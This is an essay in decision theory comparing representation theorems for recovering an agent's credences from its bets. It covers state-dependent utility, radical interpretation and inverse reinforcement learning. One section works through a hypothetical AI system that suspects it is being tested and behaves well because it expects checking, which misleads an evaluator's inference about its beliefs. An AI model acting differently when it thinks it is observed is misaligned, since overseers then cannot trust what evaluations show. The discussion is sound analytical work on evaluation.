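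(0.7 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.7,

and the second gives a credence in dry weather of

(0.6 − 1) / (0 − 1) = 0.4.

The total is 1.1. Elliott can restore a total of 1 by adding the condition that the order of the outcomes makes no difference, which seems very plausible. Even without that condition, it is doubtful that 1.1 describes the agent's beliefs, because the agent may have one settled opinion about rain and be responding to the wording.

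### Doing without exact consistency

Most people would not give exactly the same fraction for every gamble on rain, so Elliott also proves a version without that axiom, in which the observer records the smallest interval that contains all the fractions. For example, suppose someone is offered bets on a ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn of red, black and yellow balls. They value a bet on black at 0.3 and a bet on "red or yellow" at 0.6, slightly less than the 1/3 and 2/3 at which they value the bets with known chances. The bet on black implies a credence in black of 0.3. The bet on "red or yellow" is a bet against black, so it implies a credence in black of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the interval is 0.3 to 0.4.

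Elliott reads such an interval as a limit on what the person's credence could be. The person might have a precise credence of 1/3 and value bets inconsistently, or might have no precise credence at all. Neth's theorem does not apply to this person, because their choices break *Alternative Prize*. But Elliott's interval is reliable only if the person roughly maximises expected utility, and Elliott admits that people with imprecise credences may follow a very different rule.

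### Two answers about the same agent

The table compares the main versions of the two theorems.

| | Elliott | Neth |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent must do | Maximise expected utility over simple gambles | Rank bets with the same two prizes consistently |
| What there must be enough of | Outcomes | Events |
| What the observer learns | Utilities, and credences that need not be probabilities | Probabilities |

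Both theorems allow the agent to choose badly among complicated options, such as Allais's three-prize lotteries. Elliott argues that much of the evidence against expected utility theory comes from such options, and that the theory is probably close to the truth for simple ones. In support, Elliott notes that even the psychological models built to explain people's departures from the theory closely resemble it. In these models, people usually choose the option with the highest weighted average utility.

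This support is weaker than it looks, because the weights in those models are not always credences. In cumulative prospect theory, which Elliott describes as widely thought the most accurate of them, a weight usually combines a credence with an attitude to risk. Suppose Ann thinks that three horses are equally likely to win a race, so that her credence in each is 1/3. She gives small chances too much weight and large ones too little, according to

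φ(P) = 0.125 + 0.75·P

for any chance between impossible and certain. For a prize with a utility of 1, she values a bet on one horse at 0.375, a bet on two horses at 0.625, and a coin toss at exactly 0.5. Since she treats coin tosses correctly, and her values for a bet and its opposite add up to 1, she can satisfy all of Elliott's axioms.

An observer using Elliott's theorem would conclude that Ann has a credence of 0.375 in each horse, for a total of 1.125. An observer using Neth's would see that she treats the three horses alike and conclude that each credence is 1/3. Both descriptions fit all her choices between simple gambles. In the first, she has incoherent beliefs and uses them properly, while in the second she has coherent beliefs and gives them the wrong weight. Each observer has a proof that the answer is unique, but Elliott's proof assumes the expected utility rule and Neth's assumes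 that the answer is a probability function.

Elliott's theorem guards against this mistake by using the preferences the agent would have if it were neutral about risk. But an observer who sees only Ann's actual choices doesn't know those preferences. Asking her what chance she gives each horse would probably help more.

### Whether credences have to be probabilities

Neth objects that Elliott's credence function need not be a probability function, and so cannot be a basis for ascribing subjective probabilities to partly irrational people. Neth is right, but the objection counts against Elliott only if people's credences are probabilities. Elliott maintains that most people's are not, in which case no probability function could describe them accurately. Neth doesn't deny that such people exist, but sets them aside.

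Elliott is right about the person who is unsure about 1,001. That person really does have a credence of 0.4 in an impossibility, and forcing it to zero would make their bets impossible to explain. Ann's case favours Neth, because her beliefs are coherent and Elliott's theorem gives the wrong ones. An observer who does not know which kind of agent they are studying could first check whether its bets satisfy Neth's axioms. If they don't, as when the agent prefers X to "X or Y", then no probability function matches its ranking and Elliott's method becomes worth trying. If they do, the observer at least knows that coherent beliefs are a possible explanation.

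Neth also wants credences that an adviser can use, and incoherent ones are awkward for that. Suppose Ann is offered a prize with a utility of 1 whichever horse wins. The offer is worth exactly 1, but adding up the three credences from Elliott's theorem would value it at 1.125. An adviser who relied on that sum would tell her to turn down a certain prize worth 1.1 in favour of this one. Elliott's theorem covers only gambles with two outcomes, so it doesn't justify adding the credences. Ramsey needed further axioms about gambles with more outcomes to make credences add up properly, and Elliott left them out because ordinary people are less likely to satisfy them.

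## Whether the recovered probabilities are the agent's beliefs

Ann's two observers disagreed because they made different assumptions about how she bets. The probabilities recovered with Neth's theorem can also differ from an agent's beliefs even when those beliefs are coherent and the agent bets without mistakes. Theorem 2 establishes that only one probability function matches the agent's ranking of test acts, but not that this ranking matches what the agent believes. To infer beliefs from the ranking, Neth uses Savage's definition of comparative probability, which works only if the agent values a prize equally whichever event brings it. Economists call the failure of this condition state-dependent utility.

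### Prizes that change in value

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane explained the problem in 1990 with an example about two currencies, which Baccelli adapts in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019). In a simplified version, someone is indifferent between receiving $100 if an event E happens and receiving $100 if it doesn't. An observer who pays in dollars concludes that their credence in E is 1/2. But suppose that a euro will be worth one dollar if E happens and two dollars if it doesn't, and that the person cares only about how many dollars they end up with. Receiving €100 if E doesn't happen is then worth twice as much to them as receiving €100 if it does, so an observer who pays in euros concludes that their credence in E is 1/3.

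The bets each observer sees satisfy all of Neth's axioms. If the observers compared notes, they would find that the person breaks *Outcome Independence*, because the ranking depends on the currency. They still couldn't tell from the bets which currency, if either, keeps a constant value for the person.

In general, suppose that a prize x has a utility of m(s)·u(x) in state s, where the multiplier m(s) is a positive number. If the agent maximises expected utility with credences P, the test act bXw is worth

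Σ P(s)·m(s)·u(b) over the states in X, plus Σ P(s)·m(s)·u(w) over the other states.

Let M be the sum of P(s)·m(s) over all states, and define a new probability function by

Q(X) = (Σ P(s)·m(s) over the states in X) / M.

The value of the bet is then

M·(u(w) + Q(X)·(u(b) − u(w))).

Only Q(X) depends on the event, so the agent prefers whichever bet has the higher Q. Neth's method therefore recovers Q, which can be very different from P if the multiplier varies.

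The agent can satisfy all six axioms. Its ranking is the same for every pair of prizes, as *Outcome Independence* requires, and it still prefers b to w. *Restricted Ordering*, *Certain Prize* and *Alternative Prize* hold because Q is a probability function. *Event Richness* holds if the agent can divide the states with coin tosses unrelated to the multiplier, since Q then gives each sequence of tosses the same probability as P does. The axioms allow rain to change the value of every prize by the same factor, though they exclude an agent for whom rain makes only umbrellas more valuable.

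Offering more complicated bets doesn't settle whether the recovered probabilities are the agent's beliefs. Baccelli points out that P(s)·u(x) equals q(s)·(P(s)/q(s))·u(x) for any credences q that give every state a positive probability. An agent with credences q and utilities (P(s)/q(s))·u(x) therefore makes the same choices as an agent with credences P and utilities u(x), even among all of Savage's acts. Both agents satisfy P3 and P4, the two axioms that are supposed to keep Savage's utilities independent of the state.

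Ramsey's method has the same weakness. An agent might have a credence of 1/3 in heads but find every prize worth twice as much after heads as after tails. It would not care if the observer swapped the prizes in a coin bet, so Ramsey's observer would wrongly record a credence of 1/2.

An agent's values distort the recovered probabilities only when the state changes how much better one prize is than another. Feelings about the state itself need not distort them. If someone hates rain, a wet day lowers their utility by the same amount whichever bet they hold, so the loss cancels out when they compare bets.

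### An AI system that suspects a test

AI systems sometimes suspect that they are in a test, and a test could easily change what a prize is worth to them. The numbers here are invented and don't describe any actual system. Suppose an AI system has a credence of 0.9 that it is in a test and 0.1 that it is in real use. Prizes in a test are worth a tenth as much to it, perhaps because it expects to lose them when the test ends. The method then gives

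Q(test) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.09/0.19 ≈ 0.47.

The system would rather bet on being in a test than on 47 of 100 equally likely sequences of coin tosses, but it would rather bet on 48 of the sequences than on being in a test. An observer would conclude that the system thinks real use is slightly more likely than a test, when it actually thinks a test is nine times as likely as real use. An evaluator who accepted the observer's conclusion might trust the system's good behaviour too much, since the system may be behaving well because it is almost sure someone is checking.

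Many other combinations lead to exactly the same bets.

| Credence in a test | Value of prizes in a test, compared with real use |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8.1 times as much |
| 0.47 | The same |
| 0.90 | 0.1 times as much |
| 0.99 | 0.009 times as much |

The error also affects the other credences inferred from the system's bets, if those credences depend on whether it is in a test. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.8 chance that someone has planted a bug in its code if it is in a test, but a 0.1 chance if it is in real use. Its overall credence in a planted bug is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, but its bets imply (0.09 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1)/0.19, or about 0.43.

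The method correctly recovers some of the agent's credences, such as the one for a coin toss that has nothing to do with the test. It also recovers the 0.8 correctly, because dividing the Q of "test and bug" by the Q of "test" cancels the multiplier.

### What it takes to correct the error

The simplest remedy is to assume state-independent utility. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls this a convention that the axioms don't imply and that doesn't affect choices, so no bet could show it was false. The assumption is often sensible, but much less safe when an event affects what the agent can do with the prize, as a test might.

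Another remedy is to describe the prizes more fully, so that "the better prize, in a test" and "the better prize, in real use" are different outcomes, with utilities of 0.1 and 1. Suppose the worse prize has a utility of 0 in both cases. A gamble that gives the better prize in a test and the worse one in real use is worth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the system. Dividing by the utility of the better prize in a test, as in Elliott's theorem, gives 0.09/0.1 = 0.9, the correct probability of a test.

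But the observer has to know that the first outcome is worth a tenth as much as the second, and no ordinary bet can establish this. While the system is uncertain whether it is in a test or in real use, nobody can offer it a choice between getting the prize in one and getting it in the other. The observer could ask the system to imagine the choice, but would then be relying on more than its actual choices. In an earlier article on whether bets reveal beliefs, Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences of this kind, which go beyond choices.

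The economist Jacques Drèze proposed letting the agent influence the event. Suppose the system receives the better prize whether or not it is being tested, but values it at 0.1 in a test and 1 otherwise. It can press a button that it believes will reduce the chance of a test from 0.9 to 0.8. The prize's expected value is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 without the button and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28 with it, so the system has a reason to press. A system that had a credence of 0.47 in a test and valued the prize equally in both situations would have no reason to press.

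The observer can measure how much the button matters to the system. If coin tosses gave the system a 68% chance of the better prize with the button pressed, it would find this about as good as getting that prize for certain without pressing, since 0.19/0.28 ≈ 0.68. Of all the combinations that produce the original bets, only the one with a credence of 0.9 also produces this figure.

To do this calculation, the observer must know how much the system thinks the button will change the chance of a test, which is another belief. The observer needs less information to reach a less precise conclusion. If the system values the button more when it holds the better prize than when it holds the worse one, prizes must be worth less to it in a test, so its credence in a test must be higher than its bets suggest. The practical drawback is that an evaluator would have to give the system some control over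 whether it is in a test.

Drèze and the economist Aldo Rustichini claimed in 2004 that influence of this kind is the only way to identify beliefs and state-dependent utilities separately. Baccelli disagrees, and also argues that the problem is less serious for agents that don't maximise expected utility. The cautious agent that squares its probabilities shows how this can happen. If its credence that it is in a test is 0.9, and prizes are again worth a tenth as much there, it values a bet on a test at 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081, a bet on real use at 0.1² × 1 = 0.01, and the better prize for certain at 0.109. An observer who compared these bets with coin tosses would infer credences of about 0.86 in a test and 0.30 in real use. These add up to 1.16, which breaks *Alternative Prize*, so the observer can tell that there is a problem, but not what the right credence is.

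Watching how the system responds to new information doesn't separate the two explanations. Suppose that a certain clue turns up in 80% of tests and 20% of real uses, and that the system knows this. Seeing the clue multiplies the odds of a test by four, so the system's own odds rise from 9:1 to 36:1, and the odds implied by its bets rise from 0.9:1 to 3.6:1. A system with a true credence of 0.47 would change its bets in exactly the same way.

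The economist Jay Lu showed in 2019 that observing how often an agent's choices change over many occasions can help. If the system is in a test 90% of the time, the clue turns up on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of occasions, and the observer can tell from the bets when the system has seen it. A system with a credence of 0.47 would expect the clue only 48% of the time, so the observer can reject 0.47, but only by assuming that the system's credence matches the true frequency of tests. If the system had a credence of 0.9 but was in a test only 30% of the time, the clue would turn up on 38% of occasions and the observer would wrongly infer a credence of 0.3. The method therefore recovers the frequency of tests, which an evaluator already knows, instead of the system's belief.

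### Defining credence and measuring it

Whether 0.47 is a mistake depends on what credences are. Neth distinguishes two views. *Constructivists* define credences in terms of preferences, so Ann's credence of 0.3 in rain just describes how she would bet. *Realists* think she has the credence whether or not she bets, and that her preferences are evidence of it. Savage was a constructivist. Elliott thinks credences are implicit attitudes, which can influence what people do without their awareness. Neth's theorem is compatible with both views. Comparativism combines them by being realist about comparisons of likelihood and constructivist about the numbers.

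For a realist, 0.47 is a measurement error. A constructivist who defines credence by test acts has to say that it is the system's credence. This has some appeal, since the number is useful. An adviser who combined 0.47 with state-independent utilities would recommend the right choice among any of Savage's acts, because the mistakes about the system's beliefs and values cancel out.

But the definition gives the person with the two currencies two different credences in the same event, depending on which currency the observer pays in. It also makes the system's interest in the button hard to understand. A constructivist could respond by including preferences about buttons in the definition. That may well work, but it means giving up the idea that simple bets are enough.

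### Zynda's rival descriptions

Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), points out that preferences which fit an expected utility maximiser with probabilities also fit an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. Take Ann's credence of 0.3 in rain. One of Zynda's rival descriptions multiplies every credence by nine and adds one, which gives 3.7 for rain and 7.3 for dry weather. If a bet has a utility of 10 in the rain and 2 otherwise, its expected utility is

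0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4.

With the new numbers, multiply as before and then subtract each utility once:

(3.7 × 10 − 10) + (7.3 × 2 − 2) = 39.6.

This is nine times 4.4. The same ratio holds for every bet, so the two descriptions always agree on which bet Ann prefers. Zynda concludes that a theorem showing probabilities can describe her does not show that she has them.

The natural reply is that 0.3 and 3.7 are the same credence on different scales, just as one temperature has different numbers in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Anyone who gives this reply has to explain which differences are only differences of scale. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* sets out several possible answers. A numerical realist thinks at most one set of numbers is correct. A scalar realist allows multiplication by a constant, as when converting metres to inches. A structural realist also allows scales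 that require a different formula for combining credences with utilities. The table applies these views to rival descriptions of Ann that all fit her preferences.

| Description of Ann's belief in rain | Numerical realist | Scalar realist | Structural realist | Constructivist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, on a scale from 0 to 10 | Different | Same | Same | Same |
| 3.7, on Zynda's scale | Different | Different | Same | Same |
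| 2.0, which is 10 to the power 0.3 | Different | Different | Same | Same |
| Credence of 0.55, which she squares before betting | Different | Different | Different | Same |
| Credence of 0.75, with prizes worth a seventh as much in the rain | Different | Different | Different | Same |

The paper defends structural realism by analogy with length. People normally add the lengths of two rods to find how long they are end to end. They could instead label each rod with 10 to the power of its length and multiply the labels, and the rods would be no different. Hooke's law would need a new formula, but it would describe the same springs. In the same way, Zynda's scale changes the formula for expected utility without changing anything about Ann.

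The last row is different because no change of scale could produce it. A structural realist requires one conversion that works for every credence and one that works for every utility. Ann's better prize has a single utility in the ordinary description but two in the rival one, depending on the weather. The two descriptions therefore differ on what she believes and wants. This also seems right to me intuitively, since someone who is fairly sure of rain is in a different state of mind from someone who doubts it.

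Zynda considers a more modest realism, on which only what all the rival descriptions have in common is real. Many philosophers think they share only the ordering of events by likelihood, which would suit comparativism. This doesn't solve the problem of state-dependent utility, which can also change the ordering inferred from choices. The AI system, for example, thinks a test is more likely than real use but bets as if real use were more likely.

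### The indifferent monk

Eriksson and Hájek's Zen monk has no preferences but still expects rain after seeing dark clouds. This is a problem for anyone who defines credences as patterns in preferences, because the monk would then have no credences. A constructivist could appeal to the bets the monk would prefer if he wanted something. But gaining desires might also change the monk's beliefs, so the definition would need some way to hold them fixed without already saying what they are.

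Realists can agree with Neth that the monk has credences nobody can measure. The observer can at least tell from the monk's lack of preferences that the method won't work.

If an agent is indifferent only in some states, the observer gets no such warning. Suppose the AI system does not care about prizes in a test, so its multiplier there is zero. It still prefers the better prize overall, because it might be in real use, and it can satisfy all six axioms. But Q(test) is now 0/0.1 = 0, so the observer would conclude that the system is certain it is not in a test, when its credence that it is in one is 0.9.

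### Whether representation theorems can be foundations

Meacham and Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), object to basing decision theory on these theorems. Philosophers have used them to say what credences and utilities are and to justify rules of rationality, but Meacham and Weisberg think the theorems can do neither.

Their objection to the first use is a dilemma. If the theorem is meant to describe beliefs in the ordinary sense, it is inaccurate, because real people break the axioms. If "credence" just means whatever number the theorem produces, the description can't be wrong, but it is no longer interesting. Neth's weaker axioms help with the first problem, because people with Allais preferences can satisfy them. They don't solve it, because the AI system satisfies every axiom and the theorem still misdescribes its beliefs. A constructivist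 can avoid the inaccuracy by stipulating that 0.47 is the system's credence, but that wouldn't tell an evaluator whether the system thought it was being tested.

Realists can accept much of this. If preferences are only evidence of credences, the theorem has to recover credences accurately when its conditions hold, but it doesn't have to define what credences are. The observer also needs independent reason to believe that those conditions hold, including the condition that the prizes keep their value.

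The second use is a new argument, suggested by Neth, for why credences ought to obey the laws of probability. On this argument, if rationality requires the axioms, a rational agent's comparisons of likelihood must fit a probability function, whether or not the agent maximises expected utility. This follows directly from the theorem for a constructivist about comparisons, but a realist also needs the premise that the agent's bets reflect its comparisons. Without that premise, the argument shows only that a rational agent bets as if its beliefs were coherent.

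## Whether the theorem escapes the inverse reinforcement learning result

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds for every policy, including that of an agent whose bets satisfy all six of Neth's axioms. Such an agent's choices would be the same whether it wanted the prizes it wins, hated them or didn't care about them, so an observer who checks those choices against the axioms can't rule out any reward function. Neth is looking for beliefs, though, and the observer could still learn those if every explanation of the choices assigned the agent the same beliefs, but only some of the explanations do.

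McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, come closest to making this comparison in print. Their observer knows exactly how a system would respond to any series of inputs, and looks for beliefs and a goal that would make its behaviour the best way to reach that goal. Every deterministic policy is the only best policy under some combination of beliefs and goal. It is enough for the system to believe that doing anything else would permanently ruin its chances of reaching the goal. Assuming perfect rationality therefore doesn't help an observer who knows neither the beliefs nor the goal. McGregor and colleagues note that the classic representation theorems leave much less freedom, but those theorems start from preferences rather than from behaviour alone.

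Nobody seems to have published an application of the degenerate pairs to test acts. The derivations below provide one, using Armstrong and Mindermann's planners and Neth's definition of comparative probability.

### From choices to preferences

A complete policy includes everything an experimenter could see in a betting experiment, such as whether the agent bets on a red ball or a black one. Neth's theorem starts from the agent's preferences, but the policy alone doesn't reveal them, because an unrestricted planner can connect preferences to choices in any way.

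The theorem also concerns preferences that the agent has all at once, but an experimenter can only offer bets one after another. Elliott points out in *Radical Misinterpretation* that expected utility theory connects an agent's choice to its preferences at the moment of choosing. It doesn't determine what the agent would choose from other options, because having those options might change its beliefs. For example, an agent offered a bet on black may suspect that the experimenter has removed some of the red balls. If every offer changed the agent's beliefs, the observer would be combining choices based on many different sets of credences. Telling the agent that a computer picks the bets at random would probably help, provided the agent believed it. The discussion below assumes that the agent's beliefs stay the same throughout the experiment.

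Someone is about to draw one ball from an urn of red, yellow and black balls. The agent chooses £10 over nothing, and it bets exactly as if it wanted the money and had credences of 0.5 in red, 0.3 in yellow and 0.2 in black. It also bets on coin tosses, which provide the finely divided events that the theorem needs.

### Reversed values

Suppose the agent actually prefers getting nothing to getting £10, and its planner always picks the option the agent likes less. Here b still stands for £10 and w for nothing, although the agent now prefers w.

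If the agent takes bXw when it could have had bYw, this explanation implies that it likes bYw at least as much. bYw gives it the prize it prefers, w, whenever Y does not happen, while bXw gives it w whenever X does not happen. By Neth's definition, the agent therefore treats "not Y" as at least as likely as "not X", so it treats X as at least as likely as Y. The observer would have drawn the same conclusion from the ordinary explanation.

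The last step relies on *Alternative Prize*. The cases where neither X nor Y happens belong to both "not Y" and "not X", so the observer can remove them from both sides. Then "X without Y" is at least as likely as "Y without X". Adding the cases where both happen to both sides gives X ≽ Y.

In the urn example, the agent takes the bet on red rather than the bet on black. If it hates winning, it would have preferred the bet on black, which has a 0.8 chance of winning nothing, compared with 0.5 for the bet on red. Its credences are still 0.5 in red and 0.2 in black.

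So an observer can completely misunderstand what the agent wants and still measure its beliefs correctly. This matters because the reversed explanation is the hardest to rule out by appealing to simplicity. It also makes the experiment easier to run, because the observer can let b be whichever prize the agent takes when it can have either for certain, without knowing whether the agent wants it.

The reversal has to apply to every choice. Suppose a planner picks the preferred option when the prizes are certain, but the less preferred one when choosing between uncertain bets. The agent would then want £10 but prefer the bet on black to the bet on red that it takes, so by Neth's definition it would think black more likely than red. But it also takes a bet on "red or yellow" over a bet on yellow alone, so it would have to think yellow more likely than "red or yellow". Such preferences cannot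 satisfy both *Certain Prize* and *Alternative Prize*. An observer can reject this explanation by requiring the agent's preferences, as well as its choices, to meet the axioms, but nothing in the choices justifies that requirement.

### Bets that do not depend on the draw

An indifferent agent takes the bet on red without preferring any prize to any other. Its choices look just like those of an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms, but because it has no preferences, Neth's definition gives no ranking of events, and the agent could have any credences.

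Eriksson and Hájek's indifferent monk could mislead an observer if he had promised to bet according to a manual that a friend wrote. His bets would be perfectly orderly, and the observer would take the friend's credences for his. Without the promise, the case seems less worrying, because the observer would notice that the monk had no preferences.

The greedy agent does have preferences, but they are about its own actions. It gets its reward of 1 for taking the ticket that its policy picks, before anyone draws a ball. The expected utility of taking the right ticket is

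P(red)·1 + P(yellow)·1 + P(black)·1 = 1,

whatever its credences are. They drop out of the calculation, so its bets can't reveal them.

A more natural version of this agent likes the colours printed on its tickets. It gets 5 units of pleasure from red, 3 from yellow and 2 from black, and adds them up, so a ticket for "red or yellow" is worth 8 and one for "red or black" is worth 7. It makes the same choices as an agent with credences of 0.8 and 0.7 in those events, and the probability function derived from the theorem would represent its taste in colours. To match the bets on coin tosses as well, it would need to like all 1,024 sequences of ten tosses equally, and each of them half as much as a sequence of nine. The axioms do not exclude this taste, although it is very strange.

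The experimenter can test whether the agent simply likes red tickets by pouring a lot of black balls into the urn while it watches. The agent would switch to black if it had been betting on the color it thought likely, but not if it just liked red tickets. But the test can't rule out that the agent likes red tickets only until it sees someone add black balls. A reward of this kind is always consistent with the agent's policy, even when the policy covers every possible history.

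A strange belief can explain the same choices as a strange reward. Suppose the agent wants £10 and is perfectly rational, but thinks the experimenter will ignore the ball and pay only if the agent takes the ticket the experimenter expects. Its beliefs about the urn then have no effect on its bets. McGregor and colleagues use a similar belief in their proof, that the system must act exactly as it does or fail. They doubt that attributing such a belief to a real agent would often be useful, but admit that their framework provides no way to judge which attributions are better.

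### Swapped beliefs

In each of these cases, the agent's credences either stay the same or don't affect its bets. If the planner is unrestricted, the agent could also be using credences quite different from the ones the observer infers.

Suppose the agent wants £10 and tries to win it. Its credences are now 0.2 in red, 0.3 in yellow and 0.5 in black, but its planner treats every bet on red as a bet on black, and vice versa.

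| Bet on | Credence in the ordinary explanation | What the planner takes the bet to be on | Swapped credence in that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | Black | 0.5 |
| Yellow | 0.3 | Yellow | 0.3 |
| Black | 0.2 | Red | 0.2 |
| Red or yellow | 0.8 | Black or yellow | 0.8 |
| Red or black | 0.7 | Black or red | 0.7 |
| Yellow or black | 0.5 | Yellow or red | 0.5 |

The two columns of numbers are identical, so the agent ranks the bets in the same order under both explanations. In general, let s(X) be the event X with red and black exchanged. The agent's swapped credence in X is P′(X) = P(s(X)), and its planner values a bet on X according to P′(s(X)). Swapping twice changes nothing, so

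P′(s(X)) = P(s(s(X))) = P(X).

The same method works for any rearrangement of the colours, as long as the planner undoes it. With ten colours, there would be 3,628,799 alternatives to the ordinary explanation.

The swapped agent satisfies all six axioms, so by Neth's theorem, only one probability function matches its ranking of bets. That function gives red a probability of 0.5 and black 0.2, but the agent believes that black is more likely than red.

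Zynda's rival description of Ann kept her ranking of events, so a structural realist could call it the same belief on another scale. That reply doesn't work here, because no change of scale could turn one credence into two different ones. Red and "yellow or black" both have a credence of 0.5 in the ordinary explanation, but 0.2 and 0.8 respectively in the swapped one.

Simplicity helps a little more here than it did with reversed values. The swapped planner needs an extra instruction to exchange the colours. If that instruction took 20 bits, the usual simplicity prior would make the swapped explanation about a million times less probable than the ordinary one. This is a good reason to prefer the ordinary explanation, but it depends on the observer's prior, and no bet could confirm that the prior is right.

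### The premise that connects bets to beliefs

The observer can infer beliefs from bets only by assuming that the agent puts the prize it prefers on the event it thinks more likely. Neth presents this as the intuition behind Savage's definition. The swapped agent violates this assumption because it thinks black is more likely but stakes the £10 on red. The colour lover violates it because it doesn't care about the prize. Any agent that values a prize more in some states than in others also violates it.

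This premise fits Armstrong and Mindermann's description of a normative assumption. It concerns the planner, and observing choices can't establish it, because the swapped agent and the ordinary one choose identically. The theorem therefore doesn't escape their result. It shows that an observer who makes one fairly modest assumption about the planner can recover an agent's credences, even though its values remain unknown.

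A constructivist like Savage would object that the premise is true by definition, so the swapped agent is impossible. But the constructivist would then have to say that the agent had thought red the most likely colour, even if a red ball astonished it.

The premise is much weaker than full rationality. Suppose an experimenter can pay any of five amounts of money for each of the three colours. There are 5³ = 125 acts, which make 7,750 pairs. A theory of full rationality restricts the agent's choice in every pair. The premise applies only when both acts use the same two prizes, which is true of 280 pairs, or under 4%. If the observer uses one pair of prizes throughout, the number falls to 28. The observer can even allow for an agent that always puts the prize it prefers on the *less* likely event, as the reversed agent shows.

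Behaviour can test some of the observer's assumptions. If the agent has coherent credences, cares only about the prizes and follows the premise, its choices between test acts must satisfy Neth's rationality axioms. Someone who makes Ellsberg's choices shows that one of these assumptions is false, though not which one. An agent whose choices satisfy the axioms might still have swapped beliefs.

Another test is to show the agent the ball before it bets. If the ball is red and the swapped agent sees this correctly, it becomes certain of red, but its planner mistakes the black ticket for the red one, so it takes the black ticket and wins nothing. The ordinary agent takes the red ticket and wins £10.

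The swapped explanation can survive this test only if seeing a red ball makes the agent certain that the ball is black. The agent would then have a state that red balls cause and that leads it to bet on red, and it's hard to see why anyone should call that state a belief about black. We can't answer this question by observing more bets, because it is about what makes something a belief.

### Radical interpretation

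Philosophers have asked that question since at least the 1970s under the name *radical interpretation*, the title of a 1973 article by Donald Davidson. Davidson was concerned with language. Whether someone accepts a sentence depends both on what they believe and on what they mean by it, so an interpreter who knows neither has to work out both together. Davidson proposed looking for an interpretation that makes the speaker consistent and mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards.

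In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis posed a more general version of the problem. An imaginary observer knows every physical fact about a man, including what happens inside his body, and has to work out what the man believes, wants and means. This observer knows even more than Armstrong and Mindermann's, but Lewis thought the observer would still need principles about how beliefs and desires normally relate to evidence and behaviour, and he proposed six.

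Two principles are relevant to Karl's bets. The Rationalization Principle requires his beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. The Principle of Charity requires his beliefs and desires to be roughly what ours would have been if we had lived his life. For beliefs, this means that some common way of learning should lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his.

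Together these principles count against all the strange explanations of the urn bets. An indifferent agent has no reason to take any ticket, and a reversed one has good reasons to take the other ticket. The greedy agent has a reason for its choices, but most of us in its place wouldn't have come to love taking particular tickets. Elliott quotes a similar claim from Lewis's later work, that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. Charity also excludes the swapped agent that becomes sure of black when it sees red, since no sensible way of learning leads from that evidence to that belief.

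Lewis thought that principles like these help to define "belief" and "desire". Karl might have no beliefs, but any he has must more or less fit the principles. This defence of Neth's premise is stronger than Savage's is, because it doesn't reduce beliefs to bets. A belief that red is likely has to come from suitable evidence and also make a bet on red look attractive.

Lewis admitted that compromises between the principles might leave some of Karl's attitudes indeterminate, but refused to accept that two very different interpretations could both fit perfectly. He would take a proof that they could only as a sign that some constraints were missing. Armstrong and Mindermann respond similarly to their own proof, by asking for more assumptions. They and Lewis disagree about where these assumptions come from. Lewis thinks they come from what everyone already means by "belief", whereas Armstrong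 and Mindermann describe them as priors that people share without having learned them from observation. Lewis's account seems better for the connection between beliefs and bets, because it is hard to describe an agent that thoroughly violates this connection but still seems to have beliefs. It is less convincing for desires, since people can want very odd things.

Even for beliefs, the defence supports only an approximate premise. Elliott stresses that Lewis required Karl to make sense most of the time, not to be ideally rational. Karl could therefore bet against his own beliefs now and then, whereas the theorem needs him to be consistent across infinitely many bets. A genuine swap is also possible, since someone who has mistranslated two words on the tickets can believe that black is likely while betting on red. An observer could discover the mistake by letting them point at a coloured ball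 instead of choosing a ticket, but would have to assume that they usually act sensibly on their beliefs.

Elliott also argues that the observer shouldn't test Karl's evidence and his behaviour separately, because whether a state is a belief depends partly on how he would have acted if he had seen something else. Neth's theorem leaves this out, since it uses only bets made with a fixed set of beliefs. An experimenter could include it by repeating the bets after changing what the agent has seen, as with the black balls poured into the urn. This would not exclude every alternative, but each one left would need a strange account of learning as well as of betting.

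It is less clear how to apply radical interpretation to an AI system than to a person. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, decided that the original problem had focused too much on the individual. In the revised theory, as Elliott explains it, whether a person's state counts as a particular belief or desire depends on what that state typically does in others of their kind. A person's kind is obvious, but an AI system's could be other copies of the same model, models with similar training, or all language models. It is also riskier to assume, as charity requires, that the system wants what a person would want in its place, since nobody knows what a person would want after being trained like an AI system. Neth's premise makes no claim about which prize the system prefers, so an observer can use it to measure the system's credences without assuming that the system wants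 anything a human would want.

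## Whether values can be recovered once beliefs are known

An observer who knows an agent's credences still knows very little about its values. Neth's axioms require the agent to prefer some prize to another, but they don't limit how much better that prize is or require the agent to rank all its prizes. To learn more, the observer has to assume something about how the agent weighs the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. The usual assumption is that the agent maximises expected utility, which lets the observer work out nearly everything about its values from its choices.

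### Utilities from known chances

The observer can use lotteries whose chances the agent accepts to measure the agent's utility for any prize, as in the earlier holiday example. The observer assigns £100 a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a weekend in Cardiff and a 60% chance of £100, otherwise nothing, the weekend has a utility of 0.6.

The method also works for outcomes better or worse than both reference prizes. If the agent finds a 25% chance of a car as good as £100 for certain, the car has a utility of 1/0.25 = 4. If the agent is barely willing to accept an 80% risk of a parking fine for a 20% chance of £100, the fine has a utility of −0.2/0.8 = −0.25.

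Prizes can be things other than money, and they can go to others as well as the agent. *Explaining the BDM*, a guide for experimenters, describes how to measure the utility of $5 for the subject and $10 for an opponent by comparing it with a chance of $20 for each of them. The measured utility includes any feelings the subject has about the opponent's winnings. The guide recommends using a physical randomising device for the lotteries, which presumably gives subjects less reason to doubt the stated chances.

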